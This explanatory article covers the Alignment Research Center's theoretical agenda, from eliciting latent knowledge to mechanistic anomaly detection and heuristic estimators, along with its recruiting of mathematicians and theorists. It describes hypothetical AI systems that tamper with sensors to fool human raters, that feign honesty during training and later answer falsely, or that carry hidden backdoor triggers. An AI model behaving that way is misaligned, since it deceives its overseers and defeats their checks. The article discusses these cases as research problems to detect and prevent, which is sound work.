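# Theoretical Computer Scientists and the Alignment Research Center's Search for Explanations of Neural Networks

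## What is the Alignment Research Center, and what problem did it start with?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a small non-profit that does theoretical research on AI alignment. Paul Christiano founded it in 2021. Its researchers study neural networks, the programs behind modern AI, and look for formal explanations of what these networks compute and why.

ARC uses "alignment" to mean intent alignment, which is training AI systems to be helpful and honest so that what they are "trying" to do matches what people want from them. A very capable system can still be badly aligned, for instance if it skillfully manipulates its users. ARC expects that current training methods would produce severely misaligned systems if applied with enough computing power and data. Developers might adapt before any disaster, but ARC would like alignment methods to be ready well in advance.

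### The organisation

Christiano has a doctorate in statistical learning theory from the University of California, Berkeley. He led alignment research at the AI company OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he contributed foundational work there on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs. Christiano (2021) announced the Alignment Research Center (ARC) on 27 April of that year in *Announcing the alignment research center*. ARC had two researchers, Christiano and Mark Xu, when it advertised for staff in early 2022 in *ARC is hiring!*. It now lists five.

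ARC also incubated an evaluations team, ARC Evals, with a quite different job. That team measured how existing AI systems performed as autonomous agents, while the theory team worked mostly on paper, on methods for systems that nobody had built yet. ARC Evals announced in September 2023 that it would become a separate non-profit, and about two months later it took the name METR, for Model Evaluation & Threat Research. The theory team kept the name ARC. Its leadership has changed since then:

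- April 2024: Christiano leaves for the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, where he becomes head of AI safety. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at ARC, leads the organisation in his absence.
- 2026, by the start of August: Christiano returns as executive director, the title Christiano was by then using on his own website. Hilton stays on as vice-president of research.
- September 2026: Christiano joins the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, and sits on its Safety and Security Committee.

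Christiano also remains an adviser to the Safety Institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he recuses himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that his joining neither endorsed nor criticized OpenAI's safety practices in particular. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

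### Neural networks

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results along with an adjustable offset, and applies a fixed function to the total, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. In symbols, a layer turns a list of numbers x into φ(Wx + b), where W is the table of the layer's weights, b is the list of its offsets, and φ is the fixed function. The output of one layer is the input of the next.

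Training sets the weights. It starts with random values and, over many examples, changes them a little at a time in the direction that reduces a measure of error called the loss. This procedure is called gradient descent. When training ends, engineers can read every weight, of which there may be billions, but they cannot tell why the network gives the answers it does.

### The guarded vault

In ARC's first major report, *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to get a model to report what it knows even when its ordinary outputs do not show it. The problem has since been called ELK.

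Their example is the SmartVault, a building that contains a diamond. It has a camera and many devices for stopping robbers, which together are too complicated for a person to operate, so an AI system operates them. One part of the system, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate such predicted videos. The system then searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted video would earn a high rating, and carries it out.

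People rate plans by the predicted video, but they care about the diamond itself. If the search covers enough complicated plans, it may find one that tampers with the camera or swaps the diamond for a fake, and the predicted video will look perfect. More cameras would help up to a point, but Christiano and colleagues did not want to depend on them, partly because a sophisticated enough plan might get around any set of sensors and partly because the owners would be competing with their own security system.

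They reasoned that if the predictor correctly predicts that the camera will go on showing a diamond after a thief has taken it, then the theft or the tampering must figure somewhere in its internal computation. In that loose sense, the predictor "knows" what happened. They proposed adding a reporter, a further piece of network that reads this computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If its answers were honest, people could reject the bad plans without understanding how the trick worked.

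The obvious way to train a reporter is to reward it for matching people's answers about situations so simple that people are sure what happened. Two kinds of reporter would do this perfectly. The direct translator converts the predictor's internal picture of events into human terms and answers from that. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer. Because people are right in the training examples, both reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. Their answers differ only when a plan fools people. A table in ARC's *ELK prize results* shows such a case, in which the video shows a diamond but the pedestal is empty. Asked whether the diamond is there, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". Mistakes in the training answers favor the human simulator, because it copies them while the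 direct translator is penalized for answering correctly.

To make this concrete, Christiano and colleagues supposed that the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net, a diagram whose arrows show which variables depend on which, with probabilities attached. The predictor's net might have one variable for each point in space, recording what is at that point. The human's net might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "inside a robber's pack". Direct translation is then an ordinary computation that searches the points for the diamond and sets the human's variable to match. The human simulator ignores the points and runs the human's own inference from only the video and the actions.

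The authors acknowledged that no real network is simply a Bayes net. They argued that a network might reason this way some of the time, and that a training method that fails in such a simple case is unlikely to work in a messier one.

### Builder and breaker

The vault argument is one round of what Christiano and colleagues describe as a game. A builder proposes a training strategy. A breaker describes a situation in which it might fail, including how the predictor works internally. The breaker then describes a bad reporter that training could produce in that situation instead of the good one. The builder can try to show that this story is inconsistent. If the builder can't, they have to propose another strategy, even if the story is unlikely.

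In the next round, the builder has a trusted person operate the vault and try to deceive other people, then uses that operator's answers for training. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws and the operator exploits one that an observer would never think to check. A reporter that imitates the observer now gets the answer wrong. But a reporter could get it right by imitating an observer patient enough to check all hundred flaws, and that reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

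The builder could next propose that AI assistants teach people the physics. The breaker replies that gradient descent may pick up knowledge with far less computation than it takes to train assistants who can explain it. ARC wanted a solution that needs only slightly more computation than ordinary training, because otherwise developers would have strong incentives not to use it. Even if people could somehow adopt whatever model of the world makes the best predictions, that model might have no variable for "diamond". Most of ARC's report is about matching a machine's concepts to human ones, which ARC calls ontology identification.

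Other strategies leave the training examples unchanged and penalise bad reporters for how they work. Simulating a whole person ought to be more complicated than translating a few concepts, so one strategy penalises complexity. The breaker responds by making the predictor's net bigger. This makes the translator more complex but not the human simulator, whose complexity depends only on the human's net, so at some size the simulator becomes the simpler of the two. A penalty on computing time did better, because the direct translator can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out a clever set of training examples on which this would make the direct translator faster than the human simulator.

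None of the strategies solved the problem in the worst case. Christiano still saw perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. ARC later wrote in *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* that it was no longer pursuing most of these strategies.

The method appeals to people trained in theory, who are used to discarding an algorithm when a single case defeats it and to working with simplified examples. They can go through many strategies on paper in the time an engineer would need to test one. In his essay *My research methodology*, Christiano called practical alignment messy but the worst-case version "more like a theory problem". He argued that people in mathematics and theoretical computer science surprisingly often either solve a problem or learn why they cannot, and that a clearly identified hard case for alignment would also be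 valuable.

The method is still less rigorous than mathematics. A counterexample conclusively disproves a mathematical claim, but the breaker's stories depend on what people find plausible. There is also no formal definition of what a model "knows". Christiano and colleagues worked around the missing definition by counting only blatant failures, in which the model understands the question, the answer is plainly wrong, and the model's own correct predictions show that it had the right answer available. The reliance on plausibility is harder to fix. In one of Christiano's stories, an AI predicted the world by simulating it at the level of atoms. He later noticed that no computer can run a detailed simulation of a world that contains the computer itself, though he judged that a less extreme version of the story was still plausible. ARC also concedes that its approach may completely miss strategies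 that exploit important structure in realistic networks.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability start with realistic networks, taking a trained network apart unit by unit and layer by layer to find out how it computes its outputs. If they found a unit whose value tracked whether the diamond was in the room, they could read that unit and would not need the reporter. Christiano and colleagues thought this work was extremely close to ELK. They wanted to know how complicated the interpretations would have to become, and how anyone would decide which interpretation was correct. When a familiar concept corresponds to a very complicated function of the network's internals, a reporter can easily fake the structure that investigators hope to find. The main difference they saw was that interpretability researchers study how current networks store knowledge, while ARC wanted a method that would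 work however a network stored it.

### Some terms from complexity theory

"Worst case" is a term from computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. ARC's later work uses more of that field's vocabulary. Worst-case analysis judges an algorithm by the hardest possible input, while average-case analysis uses inputs drawn at random from a stated distribution. The simplest version of quicksort, a standard sorting method, takes roughly n log n steps on a randomly ordered list of n items, but roughly n² steps if the list is already in order. Complexity theorists usually consider the worst case among possible inputs, whereas in ELK it is the worst case among the ways a trained model might work inside.

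A Boolean circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates with no loops. It takes a string of n bits, each 0 or 1, and outputs one or more bits. Theorists often use circuits as a simpler model of neural networks. A circuit with 300 input bits has 2³⁰⁰ possible inputs, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so nobody can determine everything it does by trying them all.

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. Theorists use this as a rough definition of "efficient". For n = 100, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

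NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. "Does this circuit output 1 on at least one input?" is in NP because any such input is a certificate, which can be checked by running the circuit once. coNP is the class of questions for which every "no" has such a certificate. "Does this circuit output 0 on every input?" is in coNP because a single input that produces a 1 proves the answer is "no". When the answer is "yes", nobody knows of a kind of certificate that is short for every such circuit, and most theorists believe there is none. The claim that a network never produces a dangerous output has the same form, since one bad input refutes it but there may be no short proof that it is true.

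## How did ARC pitch alignment to complexity theorists and mathematicians?

When ARC first looked for help, in the winter of 2021–22, it paid people to play the game of builder and breaker with the guarded vault as the example. It did not yet have theorems for anyone to prove.

### The ELK contest

Under the terms in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, entrants could win money without solving the whole problem. ARC offered $5,000 for any training strategy that survived all the counterexamples ARC had described so far. A strategy that ARC had not thought of could earn $50,000 if it looked promising enough or if breaking it required a new idea.

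ARC was open about using the contest to recruit. It wrote that a major purpose was to support people while they learned enough to start contributing. It offered to answer any question, however "dumb", and gave prizes for ideas it had already thought of.

By the February deadline ARC had received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, but nobody won $50,000. The awards totalled $274,000, roughly what ARC was offering one full-time researcher for a year. The number and quality of the entries surprised ARC, but most explored approaches it had also considered.

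At least one contest winner later joined ARC. Jacob Hilton won $10,000 for one proposal and shared $5,000 with Holly Mandel for another, according to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. He was on ARC's permanent team by 2023 and later ran the organisation. Some other good entries came from people ARC already knew. Holden Karnofsky, for example, would have won $15,000 but was ineligible because he sat on ARC's board.

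### Prizes for mathematics

By 2023 ARC was trying to estimate what a network does from its weights, and this work had led to questions that a mathematician could tackle without knowing anything about AI. In May, *Prizes for matrix completion problems* offered $5,000 for an answer to either of two such questions.

Both concern a matrix, a square table of numbers, with some entries known and the rest blank. The task is to fill the blanks so that the matrix M is positive semidefinite, meaning vᵀMv is at least zero for every list of numbers v. Covariance matrices, which record how random quantities vary together, always have this property because vᵀMv is then the variance of a weighted sum of the quantities, and a variance cannot be negative.

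The known entries limit what can go in the blanks. For example, if three quantities each have variance 1, and the second has covariance 0.9 with both the first and the third, then the covariance of the first and third must be between 0.62 and 1, so writing 0 in that blank would break the rule.

ARC posed two problems about filling in the missing entries of an n × n matrix to make it positive semidefinite, given m entries that include the diagonal. One was to decide quickly whether a valid filling exists. In the other, the known entries come from a product AAᵀ, which is always positive semidefinite, so multiplying out the whole product gives a valid filling. When m is small, however, that takes much longer than computing the m known entries, which needs about nm steps. ARC wanted a valid filling in roughly nm steps. It would also pay for a proof that this was impossible, even one that relied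 on a hardness assumption from the literature. It expected a correct solution to be about as easy to verify as a paper at STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science.

Nobody fully solved either problem. *Matrix completion prize results* announced three $500 awards for partial progress: one to Elad Hazan, one to Shalev Ben-David, and one shared by Som Bagchi and Jacob Stavrianos. ARC concluded that the problems were hard and that it had probably not overlooked a simple solution.

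ARC had allowed solutions a small error ε, but it wanted the running time to grow only with the logarithm of 1/ε. It now guessed that the time would have to grow with some power of 1/ε, and it thought even such an algorithm would be hard to find. In January 2024, *Polynomial Precision Dependence Solutions to Alignment Research Center Matrix Completion Problems* (Angell, 2024) presented solutions of this weaker kind.

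ARC paid $1,500 in prizes, and the work also gave it a reason to change its plans. The problems came from its search for a method whose estimate of vᵀAAᵀv would never be negative for any v. ARC now expected this to be too hard to compute, so it settled for a method that gives a non-negative estimate for a particular v once it has a proof for that v. Stavrianos went on to work with ARC, which acknowledged this in a later research post.

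### What the hiring posts asked for

In its first hiring post, from December 2021, ARC looked for people with experience "designing algorithms, proving theorems, or formalizing concepts" and hoped they had thought a lot about alignment. It was also open to people with no research background. Mathematics was useful mainly as a source of test cases and counterexamples for the builder-and-breaker game.

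ARC changed its emphasis in *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers* (2023), describing its research as now "coming up against concrete problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science" and seeking people who knew those fields "regardless of whether they have worked on AI alignment before". On its current hiring page, ARC asks for a strong theoretical background in a field such as mathematics, physics or computer science, and says practical experience of machine learning "is a plus, but is not required".

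Applicants in 2023 took a three-hour test of mathematics and computer science puzzles at home, had a half-hour phone call and spent a day at the office. The puzzles were generally easier than olympiad problems. ARC paid most people $150,000 to $400,000 a year. The permanent team was then Christiano, Mark Xu and Hilton, who mostly worked on problems independently. ARC compared the work to academic research in pure mathematics or theoretical computer science. When a reader asked why it wanted physicists, ARC answered that the style of problem solving seemed similar. Some of its topics, such as Gaussian integrals, also turn up in quantum field theory, but probability, complexity and discrete mathematics came up more broadly. Recruits could learn what they needed as they went.

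In the 2023 post, ARC called the prize problems unusually self-contained and well-posed compared with most of its work. Much of its research lay somewhere between a formal problem and an informal question, such as how to repair the faults in cumulant propagation, a method that estimates a network's average output by carrying summary statistics from layer to layer. A theorist who came for the well-posed problems would therefore have to spend a good deal of time working out what the problem was. ARC also takes fellows through MATS, a programme that places new researchers with mentors. In the MATS listing *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*, ARC says it prefers people who can do "productive research in the absence of formal problem statements".

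ARC also had to explain how this work related to preventing a catastrophe. It told applicants in 2023 that it was developing formal heuristic arguments. A heuristic argument is a deductive argument for an estimate, but unlike a proof, it can be overturned by further argument. ARC thought that a heuristic argument explaining why a network did well on its training data could be used to flag new inputs that caused unusual behaviour inside the network.

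### A mathematician's objection

One mathematician who read the 2023 post wrote a long comment explaining why they were not persuaded. At the time, ARC was promoting its conceptual work mainly through the paper *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, which offered a set of open problems. The mathematician, who admitted to not having studied the whole paper, could not see why the problems were useful or interesting. Many random mathematical statements are also open, but people care about an open problem when, for example, solving it would take a new insight or its answer would settle many other questions.

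The paper also discussed machine learning only in a brief final appendix, where ARC acknowledged that the applications were not straightforward. Anyone considering dropping their current research for ARC's would have to trust a vision that ARC had not yet written down. The mathematician still thought the job had clear attractions and that there was important work to do in related areas.

ARC replied that this view was reasonable. It had written a little about how its estimators might help with ELK, but not clearly or completely. It had focused on finding the estimators because it saw that as the main technical risk. It hoped to write a proper pitch within weeks.

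In the meantime, ARC described another use, in adversarial training, where developers look for situations in which a model fails and train it on them. Suppose developers trust a checker to recognise catastrophic actions, but it is too slow to watch the model all the time. A second network searches for a kind of situation in which the model is especially likely to fail the check. The estimator calculates the probability of failure in that kind of situation, even when failures are too rare to turn up in samples or nobody could stage the situation in a laboratory. Gradient descent then changes the model to make failure less likely. ARC hoped that this could bring the failure rate far below one divided by the number of training examples.

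A prospective recruit could learn from this what an estimator would be for, but it did not address the complaint about the mathematics. ARC also had no estimator that worked on the kind of model it was describing. In 2024, ARC published a more unified account of its plans, *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*. ARC later turned one of its central claims into a conjecture addressed to complexity theorists.

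### Talks and visits

Christiano was already well known among complexity theorists. Aaronson (2025), a leading researcher in the field, counted him among the students he had been lucky to "discover". In August 2023 Christiano gave a talk, *Formalizing Explanations of Neural Network Behaviors*, at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, a centre for the theory of computing. He argued that interpretability researchers usually aim at an informal human understanding, which makes their results hard to evaluate, while formal proofs about networks are far out of reach. He proposed a kind of explanation with much weaker requirements than a proof.

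ARC paused hiring in January 2024 and expected to resume in the second half of the year. It now takes visiting researchers year-round, typically for ten weeks, and most of its staff joined this way. Applicants can still apply directly for a permanent post, but the standard is much higher. In 2023, when visits lasted one to three months, ARC expected to offer permanent jobs to about half its visitors.

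In *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, from late 2025, a physicist describes one of the less formal visits. At a workshop on AI and physics, he had met Michael Winer, a postdoctoral physicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton who was affiliated with ARC. Winer later gave a talk at Yale about his work with ARC, and over dinner invited him to visit. During the physicist's two weeks in Berkeley, ARC gave him small projects suited to his background in statistical physics. He had expected something abstract, but found people arguing at a whiteboard about combinatorics.

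His account also shows how ARC's case for its work sounded to a newcomer. Suppose developers test a model on many inputs and establish that it does something terrible less than once in a million. That is not good enough if billions of people will use the model for years, and the developers could never run enough tests to establish a rate like 10⁻³⁰. But suppose they understood the model well enough to know that disaster requires three conditions, each with a probability below 10⁻¹⁰. If the conditions are independent, the chance of all three is below 10⁻³⁰. The hard part for researchers is finding such conditions inside a real network and justifying the assumption that they are independent.

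ARC has also sent questions to theorists who were not applying for anything. In *contributing to an open problems list*, Kumar (July 2025) wrote that ARC had submitted technical and conceptual questions about heuristic arguments to a list for ODYSSEY, a conference on alignment theory.

### Who came

The recruits came from quite different fields. MATS gives their backgrounds in its current listing for ARC, in another listing of the same name and in the profile *Eric Neyman*:

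- Jacob Hilton has a doctorate in set theory from the University of Leeds. He worked at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback, scaling laws and interpretability.
- Victor Lecomte did doctoral research at Stanford in computational complexity and other parts of theoretical computer science.
- Michael Winer comes from statistical physics, where he studied how many objects that obey simple rules can produce complex behaviour such as magnetism.
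- Wilson Wu worked on other approaches to interpretability, including compact proofs, which are short formal proofs about how well a model performs.
- Eric Neyman was a doctoral student at Columbia in algorithmic Bayesian epistemology, which applies computer science to questions about forming and combining beliefs.
- George Robinson was a doctoral student at Oxford in algebraic number theory.

Only Lecomte came from complexity theory proper. ARC's full-time research staff now consists of Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte, Winer and Wu. Robinson has left and wants to lead a London group working on the same agenda. David Matolcsi, another former researcher, has written a series of posts on ARC's overall vision and the obstacles to it. Neyman and Xu are not on the current staff list. ARC wrote in its first hiring post that it hoped to grow significantly within a few years, but its permanent research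 team has grown by only two since 2023.

### Hiring in 2026

When Christiano returned as executive director, he expected ARC to grow rapidly within months. He advertised for a chief of staff to handle hiring, communication and fundraising, and planned another round of hiring for researchers.

Christiano also wanted an automation lead. ARC's researchers already relied heavily on language models for their technical work, and he thought the models could do more and more of it. The automation lead would build better tools, make ARC's use of AI more systematic, and secure access to models and computing power. ARC's hiring page also invites expressions of interest from automation engineers, though it gives no hiring date.

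Christiano's pitch to recruits now included his estimate that ARC had about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI made its researchers' labour obsolete. Including smaller benefits, he estimated that its work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. He thought very few other jobs in the field offered as much. He also told recruits that if the approach was going to fail, there was a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

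People who do not want a job at ARC can still work on its problems through its 2026 estimation contest. Besides prizes for high scores, ARC offered $10,000 in one phase and $20,000 in the next for the method that taught it the most. ARC told entrants in its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* that it was less interested in opaque code that a language model had optimised.

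## Why did the agenda move from latent knowledge to heuristic arguments?

During 2022, ARC largely stopped designing ways to train a reporter for the guarded vault and started trying to define what an explanation is. The change grew out of the strategy in the ELK report that Christiano and colleagues had considered their best candidate, which was to examine why a model's predictions fit together. By November 2022, ARC was working almost entirely on that strategy, according to Christiano in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*.

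### Flagging an unusual reason

Suppose developers collect training examples in which the cameras show a diamond that is really there, and the predictor gets these examples right. Some mechanism in its weights makes it predict millions of pixels that look like the same diamond from several angles, moment after moment. Perhaps it has a detailed model of physics, in which the diamond's atoms keep a stable arrangement and reflect light into the cameras. We can call a description of this mechanism π.

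Now a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The predicted video looks the same as before because the fake looks like the diamond, but π no longer accounts for the video. If developers could test whether π still applied, they would know to reject the plan.

Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) means flagging an input on which a model's usual behaviour arises for an unusual reason. Unlike ordinary anomaly detection, which looks for unusual inputs, MAD can flag an input that looks normal if the model handles it in an unusual way. Christiano hoped that MAD would also catch a model that answers honestly in training only to survive, then gives deliberately wrong answers once people rely on it. Both kinds of answer might come from the same parts of the network, but for different reasons.

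A real model probably has many reasons for a prediction, and a few training examples may involve tampering that nobody noticed. Christiano's proposed test allows for this. Suppose the diamond appears safe in training because nobody tried to steal it (90% of cases), because a guard stopped the thief (just under 10%) or because of tampering (0.001%). The developers cannot tell which reasons are bad, but they are confident that bad ones account for less than 0.01% of cases. They therefore consider every subset of the reasons that accounts for at least 99.99% of cases. Such a subset must include the guard but can leave out tampering. On a new input, they check whether any of these subsets fails to account for the safe-looking diamond. If the cause is tampering, a subset that leaves it out will fail, and the test raises an alarm. The test would also raise an alarm for a harmless reason that was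 very rare in training, such as a clever new defence.

Researchers can attempt MAD without a formal definition of explanation. Christiano suggested practising on backdoors, hidden changes that make a model misbehave on a secret trigger. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* trained detectors on the internal features of language models, and on some tasks these separated normal cases from anomalous ones well. But ARC wanted a method that would work in the worst case, so it had to define precisely when two instances of a behaviour have the same cause.

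### Three steps

In the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, Christiano divided the plan into three steps:

1. Formalize heuristic arguments, so that "explanation" has an exact meaning.
2. Find explanations of important behaviours that are specific enough to tell a real scene from a faked picture of it.
3. Check whether a new instance of a behaviour has the same explanation as the old ones.

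He considered all three very difficult. He had some intuition about why formalizing and checking should be possible, and he expected significant progress on both within six months. He had no such intuition about finding explanations, which made it "a natural candidate for the main technical risk".

He argued that finding explanations might be feasible. Once an algorithm can score explanations, the search for a good one has a clear objective, much like training a network. If an explanation needs no more numbers than the model itself (175 billion for the language model GPT-3), gradient descent might learn both at the same time.

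Christiano knew that explanations can be longer than the thing they explain. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that turn on and off by rules that take perhaps 200 bits to write down, but a correlation between distant cells might depend on one particular pattern of 250 cells. He thought a search could still succeed in simple cases. A small travelling pattern called a glider produces a large correlation only if gliders often form by chance when the grid runs. A search that uses as much computation as running the grid should therefore find one too. He conjectured that finding an explanation never takes more computation than finding and running the model. He had neither a strong argument for the worst case nor a clear counterexample.

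Christiano also thought a failure here might expose a deeper problem. If gradient descent could not learn to tell safe actions from tampering even when every action was labeled correctly, ELK would be hopeless on any definition of explanation, because in an important sense the model would not "know" about the tampering. His own work focused on the simpler question of whether gradient descent could learn this distinction.

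Christiano himself raised the objection that the plan could seem to hide all the difficulty of alignment in the words "finding explanations". He answered that people usually struggle even to define what they want from an aligned system, so a well-posed search problem would be progress even if the search proved intractable.

ARC gave each step roughly a third of its research time. By 2023, however, it saw the first step as the main technical risk.

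### The presumption of independence

ARC's proposal for the first step came from ordinary mathematical practice. Mathematicians often have good reasons to believe statements that they cannot prove. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, observed that many of these reasons are valid deductions except for one kind of step. When nobody knows how X and Y are related, mathematicians treat them as independent and estimate that E[XY] = E[X]E[Y], where E denotes the average. They keep this default estimate until someone points out a reason for a correlation. The paper credited the mathematician Terence Tao with an earlier statement of the idea. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Xu, described the hope that a formal version would give a mathematical definition of a mechanistic anomaly.

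Their main example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A whole number near n is prime with probability about 1/ln n, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near one million, that is about 1 in 14. If "n is prime" and "n + 2 is prime" were independent, both would hold with probability about 1/(ln n)², which is about 1 in 191 near one million. Adding these probabilities for all n up to one million gives an estimate of about 6,247 pairs. The true count is 8,169, so the estimate is 24% too low.

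The two events are related, because whether a small prime divides n affects whether it divides n + 2. Two independent random numbers are both odd a quarter of the time, but n and n + 2 are both odd half of the time, so the estimate should double. Divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate. Two independent numbers both avoid being multiples of 3 with probability (2/3)² = 4/9, but n and n + 2 do so only when n leaves a remainder of 2 on division by 3, which has probability 1/3. The estimate should therefore be multiplied by (1/3)/(4/9) = 3/4. In general, an odd prime p contributes a factor of p(p − 2)/(p − 1)².

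| Small primes taken into account | New factor | Estimated twin primes below one million |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6,247 |
| 2 | 2 | 12,494 |
| 2 and 3 | 3/4 | 9,370 |
| 2, 3 and 5 | 15/16 | 8,785 |
| 2, 3, 5 and 7 | 35/36 | 8,541 |
| All primes | – | 8,248 |
| True count | – | 8,169 |

The factors multiply to about 1.32, and the final estimate is within 1% of the truth. The correction for 2 is valid, but on its own it makes the estimate less accurate. Christiano and colleagues did not expect even an ideal reasoner to improve with every valid argument, so they did not require this of an estimator.

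The presumption can also fail completely. Applying it to n and n + 1 gives a probability of 1 that infinitely many pairs of consecutive numbers are both prime. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. The calculated probability accounts for chance, but not for the possibility of an unnoticed relation between the numbers.

A less obvious failure involves Fermat's equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. For n = 4, the presumption gives a 2.8% chance that any solution in positive whole numbers exists, and none does. For n = 3, it implies that solutions almost surely exist, but there are none. An algebraic identity turns any solution for n = 3 into a larger one, so solutions of different sizes are not independent. Every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all.

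Such failures seem to be uncommon in practice. From a sample of Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory, the paper estimates that a convincing argument of this kind can be found for over 75% of the conjectures. It warns against taking the figure too seriously. Without a formal definition, nobody could measure how often equally convincing arguments support false statements.

### What an estimator should do

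A proof verifier is an algorithm that checks whether a proposed proof of a mathematical statement is valid. If the proof is invalid, the verifier doesn't indicate whether the statement is true. Christiano and colleagues wanted a similar algorithm for heuristic arguments. A heuristic estimator takes a formally defined quantity Y and a set of arguments π₁, …, πₘ, and returns an estimate of Y, written G(Y | π₁, …, πₘ). It does not look for arguments itself, and it gives a best guess even when it has none. It must be able to take several arguments at once, because different people may point out reasons to raise or lower the estimate.

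They asked for six properties:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y. This is linearity.
- Anyone with a proof that Y is at least zero can turn it into an argument that keeps the estimate at zero or above, whatever other arguments come with it. This is respect for proofs.
- An irrelevant argument leaves the estimate unchanged.
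- Repeating or reordering the arguments also leaves it unchanged.
- If the arguments give no reason to think that X and Y are related, the estimate of XY is the product of their separate estimates.

The requirements about irrelevant arguments and independence were informal, since the authors had no definition of "irrelevant" or of "a reason to think".

Even a simple estimator that returns the midpoint of the proved upper and lower bounds on a quantity can break these rules. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, defined in such a complicated way that nobody can prove which. Exactly one of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) equals 1, so they add up to 1. But the only provable bounds on each are 0 and 1, so the estimator gives each of them ½, and its estimates add up to 2.

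Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties. Their best attempt, cumulant propagation, lacked only respect for proofs, because it could return a negative estimate for the average of a square. They suggested a simpler setting, estimating how often a Boolean circuit outputs 1 on random inputs. Even in their example with three inputs, treating all the gates as independent gives 30/64, but the right answer is 16/64 because two of the gates share an input.

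The six properties would not guarantee a sensible estimator, so ARC posed the further open problem of finding an estimator that accepts intuitively valid arguments without also accepting spurious ones. ARC could not define "spurious", but it could name estimates that nobody expects to change much. For instance, a large revision to the estimated number of twin primes would be a major event in number theory. In such a case, there should be a formal version of the usual argument that leads the estimator to the usual answer, and the estimate should stay close to that answer whatever other arguments people add, including deliberately misleading ones. Since a programmer could pass any fixed list of cases by hard-coding the answers, ARC planned to keep a large private set of cases for testing.

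It is hard to allow the right corrections without also allowing wrong ones. Number theorists use the Cramér model, which treats the primes as a random set containing each n with probability 1/ln n. This gives the uncorrected count of twin primes. One could repair the model by proving a property of the primes and then treating them as a random set with that property, but if any property were allowed, people could reach any conclusion they liked.

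The definition of an estimator also doesn't require an explanation of why a circuit produces its outputs, which mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) depends on. An algorithm that runs a circuit on 1,000 random inputs and averages the results counts as a heuristic estimator. Its estimate may be very accurate, but it reveals nothing about the structure that produces the outputs, and it would be just as accurate if someone had scrambled that structure without changing the outputs.

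Christiano and colleagues wanted what they called deductive estimators, which reason forwards from the definition of a quantity. If 1,000 randomly chosen terms in a sum of 2²⁵⁶ terms all equal 7, most people would infer that the other terms are usually 7 as well. A deductive estimator would correct its estimate for those 1,000 terms and leave its estimates of the others unchanged. They could not state this distinction formally. Banning randomness would not capture it, because an algorithm can choose its test inputs by a fixed rule that looks random. In *ARC paper*, Jenner (2022), who had no part in the work, counted this discussion among the most interesting parts of Christiano and colleagues' paper and also among the most speculative.

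### Errors that an estimator cannot predict

Linearity and respect for proofs, the two most substantial of the formal requirements, turned out to be too weak to single out a good estimator. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, studied them for Boolean circuits. An algorithm can satisfy both by listing all the constraints they place on its estimates and solving these with linear programming, a standard way of finding numbers that satisfy linear inequalities. But its estimates can change when it receives an argument that contains no useful information.

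In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) looked for a third property, starting from the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

For example, let Y be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before any of the digits are calculated, each has an expected value of 4.5, so the estimate of Y is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. After all twenty proofs, the estimate equals the true value, 78. Before the first proof, the estimator's prediction of its next estimate should also be 90. If there were a reason to predict a higher or lower number, the current estimate should already have changed.

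The authors called this property iterated estimation. If Π is a set of arguments and Π′ is some part of that set, then

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

The name comes from the law of iterated expectations, which makes the same statement about averages in probability theory. They also proposed a more demanding property called error orthogonality:

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) · G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0,

where Π₁ and Π₂ are both parts of Π. The first bracket is the error in the estimate of Y. The equation requires that this error be uncorrelated, in the estimator's own judgement, with its estimate of any other quantity X from the same arguments or fewer. Otherwise, adding some multiple of the estimate of X would improve the estimate of Y.

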